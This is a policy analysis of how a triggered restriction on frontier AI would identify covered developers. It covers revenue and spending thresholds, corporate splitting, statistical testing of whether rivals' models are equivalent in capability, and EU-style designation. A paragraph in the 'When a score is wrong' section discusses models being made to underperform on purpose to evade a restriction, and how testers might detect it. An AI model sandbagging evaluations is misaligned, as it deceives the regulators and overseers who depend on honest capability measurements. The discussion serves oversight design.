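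| July FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | Over $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months | Both |
| Anthropic's framework | Over $500 million a year from AI | Over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Either |
| Carnegie sample text | None | Over $1 billion in the previous year, or planned for this year | Spending |

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, the July bill and Anthropic's framework also require the developer to have a model above a compute threshold. The Carnegie sample does not.

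The July bill's amounts are three-year totals, so a company becomes "large" if it averages about $17 million a year in revenue and about $333 million a year in AI spending. That spending is a third of the yearly amount in Anthropic's framework. Anthropic would also adjust its revenue figure for inflation.

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines AI-related development expenditures as amounts "paid or incurred" for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. These amounts count whether the company deducts them at once or spreads them over several years in its accounts. Companies usually spread the cost of chips and data centers, so a test based on reported yearly expenses would count only part of a large purchase.

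Running models for customers is not on the list. A company that uses the same chips to train models and to run them for customers would have to divide the cost between the two uses, and it could choose a method that kept the development share low. Revenue is easier to check, since many companies already have outside auditors verify it.

### A laboratory with no revenue

Suppose a laboratory has raised $4 billion from investors and has no product. It spends $1.2 billion a year on research and has trained a model with 3×10^26 operations.

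Under SB 53, the laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must report serious safety incidents and publish basic facts about any model it releases. It does not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, even though it only uses its models internally. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold. The act's original test would have treated the laboratory as a large developer, because the training run alone cost about $420 million at the chip prices used earlier.

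The July bill would not count the laboratory as large either, even if it spent $20 billion, because a developer must meet both conditions. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from the same two lead sponsors, would have required a company to have more than $50 million in gross revenue to be a frontier developer at all, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That would have exempted the laboratory from every duty that depends on the term.

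Anthropic's framework covers the laboratory because its spending is enough by itself. So does the Carnegie sample.

The July bill doesn't define gross revenues, so interest might count toward its $50 million line. If the laboratory keeps $4 billion in the bank at 4% interest, it earns $160 million a year, which would put it over that line in less than four months. It would still be far below California's $500 million.

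A revenue test is a poor choice when the trigger concerns automated AI research, because a laboratory without customers can put all of its computing power into research and may be the one a regulator most needs to bind.

### A large company with a small AI business

A retailer with $60 billion in yearly sales might spend $200 million a year on AI and have trained one shopping assistant with 1.2×10^26 operations.

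SB 53 treats the retailer as a large frontier developer because the law counts grocery and clothing revenue the same as AI revenue. The July bill would not treat it as large, because its AI spending over 36 months comes to $600 million. It would also fall well below the spending lines in Anthropic's framework and the Carnegie sample.

It is harder to say whether the company passes Anthropic's revenue test, because the assistant is free. If customers buy $2 billion of goods that the assistant recommends, the company could argue that its AI-derived revenue is zero, and a regulator could argue that it is $2 billion. A search engine that sells advertisements next to AI-written answers would have the same problem. The framework doesn't define AI-derived revenue, and a statute would have to.

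The compute line prevents most errors of this kind. If the retailer had used someone else's model or trained a smaller one, neither SB 53 nor the July bill would cover it. A revenue test without a compute line would be unworkable because it would bind thousands of companies that have never trained a large model.

Spending tests can also count irrelevant work. The July bill counts spending on every kind of AI. A carmaker that spends $400 million a year on self-driving software would reach $1.2 billion in 36 months, and a single general-purpose model above the compute line would then make it a large developer. The Carnegie sample avoids this by counting only work on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks.

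### A developer that splits itself up

A developer with $900 million in AI revenue and $1.4 billion in research spending could split into three companies. One would train the models and spend $700 million a year, another would employ the researchers and spend the other $700 million, and the third would sell access to customers and collect the revenue. On its own, the training company would have no revenue and spend less than $1 billion, so it would escape every current size test in the table.

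Rules on corporate groups close this gap by counting the companies together. SB 53 counts a developer's revenue "together with its affiliates", and an affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The training company's group has $900 million in revenue, so SB 53 treats the company as large. The New York law and the July bill also count affiliates together. Anthropic's short description of who is covered doesn't mention affiliates, so a bill based on it would need to mention them.

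SB 53's definition of an affiliate covers control "directly or indirectly", but the July bill's definition mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the July definition does not make a parent an affiliate of a subsidiary it owns directly. A court would probably avoid this odd result, but the same definition determines who must obey an emergency order, so a company fighting one would have a strong reason to raise the point.

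A company might also avoid the threshold by splitting the *training* between subsidiaries. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8×10^25 operations, and a sister company continues training it with another 5×10^25. The finished model is above 10^26, but neither company has used that much computing itself. SB 53 and the July bill add up affiliates' money, but they don't clearly add up their computing. Including affiliates in the definition of a frontier developer would fix this.

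Joint ventures are harder to classify because it may be unclear who controls them. Suppose two technology companies each own half of a venture and each give it $600 million a year to train a model that it doesn't sell. If neither parent controls the venture, it has no affiliates and no revenue, so it is not a large developer under SB 53 or the July bill. A $1 billion spending test would cover it, unless the parents paid its computing bills directly to keep its own spending below $1 billion.

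Neither SB 53 nor the July bill defines control. The Bank Holding Company Act offers a model, under which a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of the bank's voting shares. Under a similar rule, both parents would control the venture, and their revenue and spending would count toward its total. An emergency order against the venture would bind both parents as affiliates. An order against one parent would bind the venture but not the other parent, unless that other parent knowingly helped to get around the order.

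Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the courts to deal with bad-faith splitting. They point to veil piercing, in which a court disregards the legal separation between a company and its owners, and to similar doctrines in bankruptcy, labor and banking law. They also think evasion would be obvious among so few companies. But litigation over corporate structure can take years, and a 90-day restriction would expire long before a court ruled. A trigger-based law therefore needs a clear definition of control in advance, and a list of each developer's subsidiaries and joint ventures.

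The July bill would supply only part of that list. Large developers would have to register, and privately held ones would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of them. They would not have to list the companies they own, and a venture that did not meet the size test would not have to register.

### Last year's accounts and this month's models

SB 53 uses a company's revenue in the previous calendar year to determine whether it is a large developer. If a company starts selling a model in January 2027 and takes in $100 million a month, it passes the $500 million threshold in June but doesn't become a large developer until January 2028. If a rival's model triggered a restriction in July 2027 and the restriction used this definition, it would not bind the company for almost six months, which is longer than the usual gap between leading developers.

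Under the July bill, totals would be recalculated on the first day of every month, which removes most of that delay. A new company would still take ten months to reach $1 billion at $100 million a month, and the bill would then allow it another 90 days before most of a large developer's duties began. A grace period makes sense for writing a safety framework, but it could last as long as a trigger-based restriction.

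The Carnegie sample avoids the wait by counting planned spending. A company can change its plans or describe them vaguely, but signed computing contracts and budgets approved by its board would be fairly good evidence.

Spending is also an earlier signal than revenue, because a developer pays for a training run before the model exists and earns money from the model only after release. A company that finished a dangerous model last week and uses it only internally has already spent heavily on it but has no sales from it.

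However, a fixed spending line becomes less useful as training gets cheaper. Suppose the triggering model cost $1.4 billion in computing. If efficiency gains halve the compute needed every eight months, a rival could reach the same capability for about $500 million after one year and $175 million after two, even if chip prices stayed the same. A developer that spends $300 million a year could then afford to train such a model and still be below every spending line in the table except New York's original one.

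Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that company thresholds need updating less often than model thresholds because the companies at the frontier change slowly. That is plausible for a rule about the frontier. But if a restriction is tied to a fixed level of danger, the company threshold should depend on the cost of reaching that level, which can change a great deal in a year.

### Small but capable developers

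The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They argued that small companies can build models as risky as those of large ones, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Their letter appears in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill.

The letter quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047. The report calls generic company-level thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape" because they may miss important small developers and include big firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. Newsom's veto message had made a similar point about small, specialized models.

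The objection is sound, but DeepSeek is a weak example for choosing between company size and compute as the test, because a compute threshold of 10^26 operations would miss DeepSeek-V3 too. The trade groups also overstate how much SB 53 exempts small companies, since any developer above the compute threshold has some duties regardless of its revenue.

The usual defence of a revenue test is that a safety framework or an outside audit may cost a 40-person start-up nearly as much as it costs a company with thousands of employees. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it spared smaller companies that were "less likely to develop powerful models". Ball and Ramakrishnan add that regulators have limited time and expertise and should focus on the largest developers. California's legislators accepted much of this reasoning and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million before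 the bill passed. They also wrote into the law that smaller companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. They say they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating those developers.

The cost argument is strongest for routine duties. It is weaker for a stop order, because the danger doesn't depend on the size of the company that owns the model. A mistaken order would still hurt a start-up more, since 90 days without work on its main model could use up much of its remaining cash. That is a reason to demand better evidence before stopping a small company, and to lift the order quickly if the evidence turns out to be wrong, but not a reason to exempt the company altogether.

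The July bill takes roughly this approach. Its size tiers determine who must publish frameworks and pay for audits, but the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against any frontier developer, however small. It would be hard to find out that a small developer's model was dangerous, though, because only large developers would have to send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and only very large ones would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Testing every developer above a compute line after a trigger would catch dangerous models at small companies too, and the government could pay for the tests at companies that couldn't afford them.

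## Testing whether rivals' models are equally capable

Training compute and company budgets are only indirect evidence of what a model can do, so after one developer crosses the danger threshold, a regulator could test rivals' models directly. A finding of *capability equivalence* means that a rival's model is close enough in the dangerous capability to deserve the same treatment.

In the earlier three-company example, a restriction based on capability tests would bind Company B but not Company C. If it were based on compute or spending, it would probably bind Company C by mistake.

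Anthropic's June framework relies on the same idea. Its proposed agency would hold "all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards", and developers could challenge penalties through expedited court review. But the framework doesn't explain how the agency would establish that two models are equivalent.

### Choosing the capability and the tests

The tests should cover the capability that crossed the danger threshold and little else. If that capability was finding unknown software flaws and turning them into working attacks, a restriction based on a general programming test would also bind developers whose models code well but can't produce such attacks.

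Even a narrow capability can usually be tested in several ways, and the results can differ. In December 2025, CAISI published scores on two hacking tests as part of its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 looked equivalent on CVE-Bench, with scores of 66.7% and 65.6%, but on Cybench Opus 4 scored only 46.9% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. A regulator should therefore choose the tests and their weights before it sees any results, as CAISI (2026) did when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April.

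Testers can't measure some dangers directly, such as whether a model could help build a biological weapon, so they mostly rely on written questions. According to a Chinese translation on Huxiu (2026), *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, notes that DeepSeek's R1 model scored 38.6% on a virology test, above a human average of 22.6%. Such a score is evidence of knowledge, but it doesn't establish that the model could guide a beginner through laboratory work. A written test is more useful for comparing a rival's model with one that a fuller investigation has already found dangerous, though two models with the same score may differ in practical skill.

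Scores also depend heavily on the prompt, the computing allowed for each answer, and the scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 and the American models it tested the same scaffolds and token budgets, but it notes that its scores on one popular coding test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such differences in setup. A regulator therefore can't compare its own score for a rival with a score the first company reported, and has to run both models again under the same conditions.

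Identical conditions can still be unfair, because a scaffold that suits one model may limit another. If testers spent three months getting the best performance out of the triggering model and three days on the rival's, the rival's model would look weaker than it is. One solution is to test each model twice, with a common setup and with the best setup anyone has found for it, and use the higher score. This takes more work, but the result is closer to what a determined user could achieve.

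### Getting access to rivals' best models

Anyone can test a released model, but the public version may refuse dangerous requests, which makes it look less capable than it is. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. According to their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models used for comparison to measure those models' full ability. They ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it.

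A rival's most dangerous model may be one that it hasn't released. AI Futures Project proposes that auditors see test results for internal models and that outside groups be able to test those models themselves. Anthropic's framework would give independent evaluators access to a developer's most capable models. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a competing blueprint that OpenAI published in June would require a CAISI evaluation before release. That requirement, like the MONITOR Act's licensing system, could miss models that a company uses only internally.

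Khan, an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the government lacks the model access, testing methods and technical staff that a frontier evaluation needs. It has classified knowledge of weapons and cyber operations, but using that knowledge to test models would require security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form.

If the tests run on the company's computers, its staff might see secret test questions. If they run on the government's computers, the company would have to hand over a copy of the model, giving thieves another place to steal it. A sealed system at the company's own data center would reduce both risks, with the government controlling the test files and the company controlling the model. Building one for each developer would take time, so they should be built before any developer crosses the danger threshold.

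The law also needs to specify which version of a rival's model to test. A company may be in the middle of training, or may have a finished base model that it hasn't yet taught to use tools. The regulator could test the most capable version that exists on the day of the trigger, then repeat the test every month. If it tested only once, a company that was two months behind would stay exempt even after it caught up.

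### Setting the margin

The *equivalence margin* is the largest difference in test results at which two models still count as equivalent. With a margin of 10 percentage points, a rival's model is equivalent if its true success rate is less than 10 points below the triggering model's. Only a shortfall matters, because a rival whose model does better should be bound too.

A gap of ten percentage points can mean quite different things depending on where the two scores fall. A model that solves 62% of tasks has odds of success of 1.6 to 1, about 1.5 times the odds of a model that solves 52%. A model that solves 97% has almost five times the odds of one that solves 87%. Expressing the margin in odds would avoid this problem. On CAISI's scale for DeepSeek V4, every 200 points represents a threefold difference in the odds of solving a given task, so the gap between 62% and 52% is about 75 points.

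The margin should depend on how much less dangerous a slightly weaker model is. There is little evidence on this for any of the capabilities that worry regulators, so the first margins will have to rely on expert judgment.

If the danger threshold is a numerical score, the regulator may not need an equivalence margin. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the triggering model scored 62%. A rival model with a true success rate of 51% is outside the 10-point margin but has still crossed the threshold, so the rule should bind its developer. Equivalence testing is most useful when the trigger was a broad judgment about one model, based on many kinds of evidence, and officials can't quickly repeat that assessment for every competitor.

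### A worked example

Suppose the triggering model solves 62% of the tasks, the rival solves 55%, and the margin is 10 points. The measured gap of 7 points is inside the margin. But the tasks are only a sample of those that could test the skill, and a different sample would have given a different gap.

If each model attempts its own random sample of *n* tasks, the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample to another, is:

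standard error = √[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.55 × 0.45) / n]

With 200 tasks for each model, the standard error of the gap is 4.9 points. A 90% interval of 1.645 standard errors on either side of the measured 7-point gap runs from about −1 to 15 points. With 2,000 tasks for each model, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the interval runs from about 4.4 to 9.6 points.

The regulator has shown equivalence if the whole interval lies below 10 points, and the rival has shown that its model falls outside the margin if the whole interval lies above 10.

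| Tasks for each model | 90% interval for the gap | Is the rival weaker? | Is the gap within the margin? | Result if the regulator must prove equivalence | Result if the rival must disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1 to 15 points | Not shown | Not shown | Not bound | Bound |
| 2,000 | 4.4 to 9.6 points | Yes | Yes | Bound | Bound |

The smaller test shows neither that the rival is equivalent under the rule nor that it isn't. It doesn't even show that the rival is weaker, because the interval for the difference includes zero. The larger test shows that the rival is weaker, but by less than the margin, so it is still equivalent under the rule.

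A test with 200 tasks would often fail to identify a rival that was as capable as the triggering model. If both models had a true success rate of 62%, the regulator would have about a one in three chance of failing to prove that they were equally capable.

Giving both models the same tasks helps, because some tasks are hard for every model. Suppose they attempt the same 200 tasks, and the triggering model solves 24 that the rival fails, while the rival solves 10 that the triggering model fails. The gap is still 7 points, but the interval narrows to between 2 and 12, about as much as it would with nearly triple the number of tasks. Running each task several times also reduces random variation, but it can't make up for too few different tasks.

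These formulas assume that the tasks are independent. If 50 of them involve the same piece of software, a model that is good at using that software may solve most of them, and the true uncertainty will be greater than the formulas give. NIST, the federal standards institute that houses CAISI, argues in its report AI 800-3 that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyze results.

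### Who has to prove what

When the triggering model scores 62% on 200 tasks, a regulator that must prove a rival's model is equivalent can restrict only rivals that score above about 60%. If rivals must instead disprove equivalence, only those that score below about 44% are exempt. Whether a rival that scores between those figures is restricted depends on who has the burden of proof. With 2,000 tasks, that range shrinks to between about 49% and 55%.

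The result also depends on the standard of proof. In the 200-task example, if the regulator has no other evidence about the rival, there is roughly a 73% chance that the true gap is less than 10 points. A court that asked whether equivalence was more likely than not would find for the regulator, but the same evidence would fail under a statute that required the whole interval to lie inside the margin.

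The US Food and Drug Administration uses a similar statistical rule for generic drugs. In a typical study, volunteers take both the generic and the original, and researchers measure the peak level of the drug in the blood and the total amount absorbed. For both measures, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average to the original's must lie between 80% and 125%. This rule gives similar answers in the example, where the rival's success rate is 89% of the triggering model's. With 200 tasks, the interval is 77% to 102%, so the rival does not qualify as equivalent because the interval extends below 80%. With 2,000 tasks, the interval narrows to 85% to 93%, and the rival qualifies.

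The drug rule puts the burden of proof on the generic's maker, which wants to show equivalence. If its study is inconclusive, it can't sell the drug, so it has a reason to pay for a larger and more careful study. An AI developer facing a restriction wants to avoid a finding of equivalence. If the regulator has to prove equivalence, an inconclusive test leaves the developer unrestricted, so the developer gains from keeping the test small and delaying access to its model. If the developer has to disprove equivalence, it has a reason to provide access quickly and help pay for more test tasks.

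That is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, but a small company might then lose months of work only because nobody had written enough test tasks. The developer could reasonably carry the burden for a short waiting period, but the regulator should have to prove equivalence before stopping all of a company's training for months. The burden could also shift to a company that refused access or withheld its best model.

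### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A regulator might use an existing measure of general ability instead of building a new test for each danger. AI Futures Project suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index, or something like it, as a starting point for measuring frontier models, preferably with some private tests and a focus on risky abilities. The group also mentions letting companies use a model for AI research only if it scores below a set level on the index.

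The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, into a single number for each model. Ho and colleagues developed the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, using the formula:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer adjusts all the estimates together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them.

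The formula depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so the scale needs fixed points. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts scores of 71% for Fable 5.2 and 60% for Astra. With a slope of 0.3, it predicts 94% and 77%. A fixed gap on the index therefore doesn't translate into a fixed gap in test scores.

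The index makes it easy to convert a gap in scores into time. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 5-point gap corresponds to about four months of progress.

This estimate is less precise than it looks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but *The Epoch Brief* for October 23 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 a 166. Scores can change when Epoch AI adds results and refits the index. At the current trend, one point corresponds to almost a month, so a revision of two or three points could change a four-month gap by half.

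The gap also covers only released models, not the ones each company has internally. By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. A regulator who had judged OpenAI to be four months behind a week earlier would have been badly wrong.

#### Why a general score can mislead

A general index can also rank companies in the wrong order for a specific danger. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering. If the trigger concerned automated coding, the general index would point to the wrong leader. In a November comparison, the research firm SemiAnalysis similarly found that GPT-6.2 Astra was strongest overall but weak at software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

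Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities. They cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second pattern in the scores, which its author called "Claudiness" (strong coding with weak vision and mathematics). They also note that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence on the results without changing any questions.

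The problem is worse for a narrow danger. According to *Frontier Lag*, the index's benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, so removing dangerous biology from Company C's training data might hardly change its model's score. A model could also be mediocre overall but excellent at finding software flaws.

Models with high scores don't always do well at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the index. This gap between scores and real work is a particular concern if the trigger is the automation of AI research.

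Epoch AI has a separate cyber index, on which the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the closed ones, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. SemiAnalysis's test covers 11 fields, including cybersecurity, biology and recursive self-improvement, but it has only 206 tasks, or about 19 per field. With so few tasks, a 90% interval for the difference between two models' scores in one field would extend about 26 points in each direction. Khan observes that there is no agreed measure of recursive self-improvement. The general index could still help a regulator decide which rivals to test first.

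### Government tests of rivals' models

CAISI has already compared several Chinese models with American ones. These were general evaluations, and no restriction depended on the results, but they give an idea of what equivalence testing would involve.

Its first DeepSeek evaluation, in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that the widest gaps in ability were in software engineering and cybersecurity. The results for Kimi K2 Thinking were similar. It beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8%, but scored 40% on Cybench, against GPT-5's 73.5%.

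For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
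| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Combined score, with 95% interval | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

If scores within 10 points of each other counted as equivalent, DeepSeek V4's measured scores would be equivalent to GPT-5.5's on software repair, science and mathematics, but the two models' scores differ by far more than that on hacking. CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of the challenges. GPT-5.5 led by 460 points on the combined scale, which means its odds of solving a typical task were about 12 times DeepSeek V4's.

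CAISI's combined scale uses a simpler version of Epoch AI's formula, in which tasks differ in difficulty but have the same slope. The scale gives each of the five fields equal weight, so hacking makes up only a fifth of the combined score. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested about two months. A regulator that relied on developers' own figures could bind a very different set of companies.

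OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini had a combined score of 749 ± 46, which is 51 points below DeepSeek V4. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 105 points, so whether the two models count as equivalent would depend on the equivalence margin and on who had the burden of proof.

The Kimi K3 evaluation came closest to the kind of test a cyber trigger would require. One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Each task gives the model a known flaw and measures how far it gets toward a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's computer. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. Even a model with a true success rate of 7% would have only a 5% chance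 of failing all 41 tasks, so this result rules out equivalence under any sensible margin.

The other part was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven.

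How a regulator should treat Kimi K3 therefore depends on how the law describes the danger. If the danger is completing such an attack at all, Kimi K3 can do it. An attacker can try repeatedly, and at a 10% success rate, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. If the danger is completing the attack reliably, Kimi K3 is well behind, though ten test attempts are too few to say exactly how far. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

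These results contrast with Kimi K3's general reputation. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models in one public ranking of website coding. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the contrast, since a model that learns from another's outputs may copy the other's ordinary skills better than its hacking ability. Moonshot's use of distillation remains an allegation.

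The newest government tests have a different problem, which is that they can't measure differences between models once several can complete them. On December 2, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. Two models that both score 98% on a test might perform very differently on harder tasks, so a regulator could wrongly call them equivalent.

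### When a score is wrong

A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions or answers, which is called contamination. Contamination can make a rival look more dangerous than it is, or inflate the triggering model's score and make its rivals look safer. Public tests are the most vulnerable. DeepSeek V4 was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified test but 16 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. The two tests measure different skills, so contamination may not fully explain the larger gap on PortBench, but the difference is large enough to make public scores risky evidence for a legal order.

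The government can reduce this problem by keeping tests secret and replacing them regularly. In July 2026, NIST announced an evaluation platform that grades models using data not available elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST is also launching a sealed testing environment for researchers. However, secret tests are harder for a developer to challenge in court. An independent expert could check the questions on the developer's behalf.

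A developer might also make its model underperform deliberately, because a lower score could save it from a restriction. AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably detect this by training the model further on the relevant tasks, to see whether hidden ability appears, and by reviewing the company's research records. A regulator could also compare the test results with the model's performance in the company's own daily work. Anthropic's framework would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required evaluations. For an equivalence test, the law would also need to prohibit tampering with the model itself.

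A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. If a model completes a difficult attack without having seen the answer, it has the ability. If it fails, the testers may have used the wrong tools or allowed too little computing power, or the model may not have been trying. This is another reason to ask for more evidence than a single low score before exempting a close rival from the restriction.

### How long testing takes

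AISI and CAISI published their first results for Kimi K3 seven days after Moonshot released it, but only for a small set of cyber tests. CAISI's broader report on Kimi K2 Thinking appeared 36 days after that model's release. *Red Lines* recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major release. Seventy-two hours might be enough time to prepare a warning, but probably not to gather evidence that could support stopping a company's work.

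Writing the tests takes much longer than running them. A regulator with enough computing power can run thousands of tasks at once, but if an expert needs 20 hours to write and check each one, 2,000 tasks will take 40,000 hours, or about a year's work for 20 people. The regulator would have to prepare the tasks before anyone knew which capability would trigger a restriction, and replace them as models improved.

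The government could also regularly test the models of every developer above a compute threshold, so that it already had recent results when one of them crossed the danger threshold. Only the closest rivals would then need another test. Khan puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five, so this is manageable if the government has the staff.

The law also has to set a rule for the period while testing continues. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. If the same rule applied to rivals after a trigger, they would benefit from slowing the tests down. Restricting them until testing finished would let a slow agency keep a harmless company idle indefinitely. A restriction with a fixed end date would limit both problems. The July FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would last 45 days, slightly longer than CAISI took to report on Kimi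 K2 Thinking. But to issue one, the Secretary would need a preliminary finding about the rival's own model before the tests had begun.

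## Designation by a regulator

Under a designation system, a regulator brings a company or a model under the rules by naming it and giving reasons. A threshold based on compute records, company accounts or test scores can misclassify a developer. A regulator that may weigh all of these, along with anything else it knows, has some chance of correcting such mistakes. Governments already designate insurers, banks and online platforms, and the European Union's AI law also provides for designation.

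### How a designation runs

The law sets the criteria for designation. Some are numerical, such as a company's assets or number of users, and others need judgment, such as whether its collapse could harm the wider economy. When a company seems to meet the criteria, the regulator sends it a notice with reasons. The company responds in writing or at a hearing, and the regulator then makes a formal decision. It usually publishes the company's name so that customers and competitors know whom the rules bind. It later reviews the decision and ends the designation if the company no longer meets the criteria.

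Many laws shorten this process with a *rebuttable presumption*, which treats a company as covered once it passes a set number, unless the company proves it should be exempt. In the three-company example, suppose the number is 10^26 FLOP, Companies A and C are above it, and Company B is just below. The rules cover A and C from the start, though C can try to get out by showing that its coding model knows little biology. They don't cover B until the regulator builds a case of its own, so delay tends to help B and hurt C.

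### The EU AI Act

The *EU AI Act* applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced ones. Under Article 51, a model is in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such models.

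Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers usually learn this before they pass it. They plan large training runs well ahead and allocate the computing up front, according to the Act's introductory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The Commission could therefore know about a run months before the model exists, which would help any regulator that had to list a company's rivals on the day a restriction was triggered.

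When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support. Company C's argument would probably fail, because systemic risk covers more than biology and a strong coding model may be good at hacking. Under a rule that followed a biology trigger, the test could be only whether C's model had the biological capability, and C would then have a good chance of succeeding. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's reply and does not suspend the developer's duties in the meantime.

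For models below the line, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning from its panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute, or stand-ins such as the cost or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences
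- benchmark results, the ability to learn new tasks, autonomy, and access to tools
- the number of business and individual users

These criteria would let the Commission cover Company B, or a model whose long reasoning at run time makes it stronger than its training compute suggests. They might not cover a model like Evo 2, because a model that handles only DNA may not count as "general-purpose". User counts are poor evidence of danger. The Act presumes a high impact on the European market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but a model used only inside a company has no outside users. Annex XIII also gives no weights for the criteria and no margin for judging equivalence, so two officials could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

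Another article of the Act applies a rule from EU product law, which gives companies at least ten working days to comment before an adverse decision, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. The Commission could in principle designate a model within a few weeks. Removing a designation takes longer, because a developer can ask for reassessment only after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons, and the Commission "may decide" whether to reassess the model. A 90-day restriction that depended on the designation would expire before the developer could apply.

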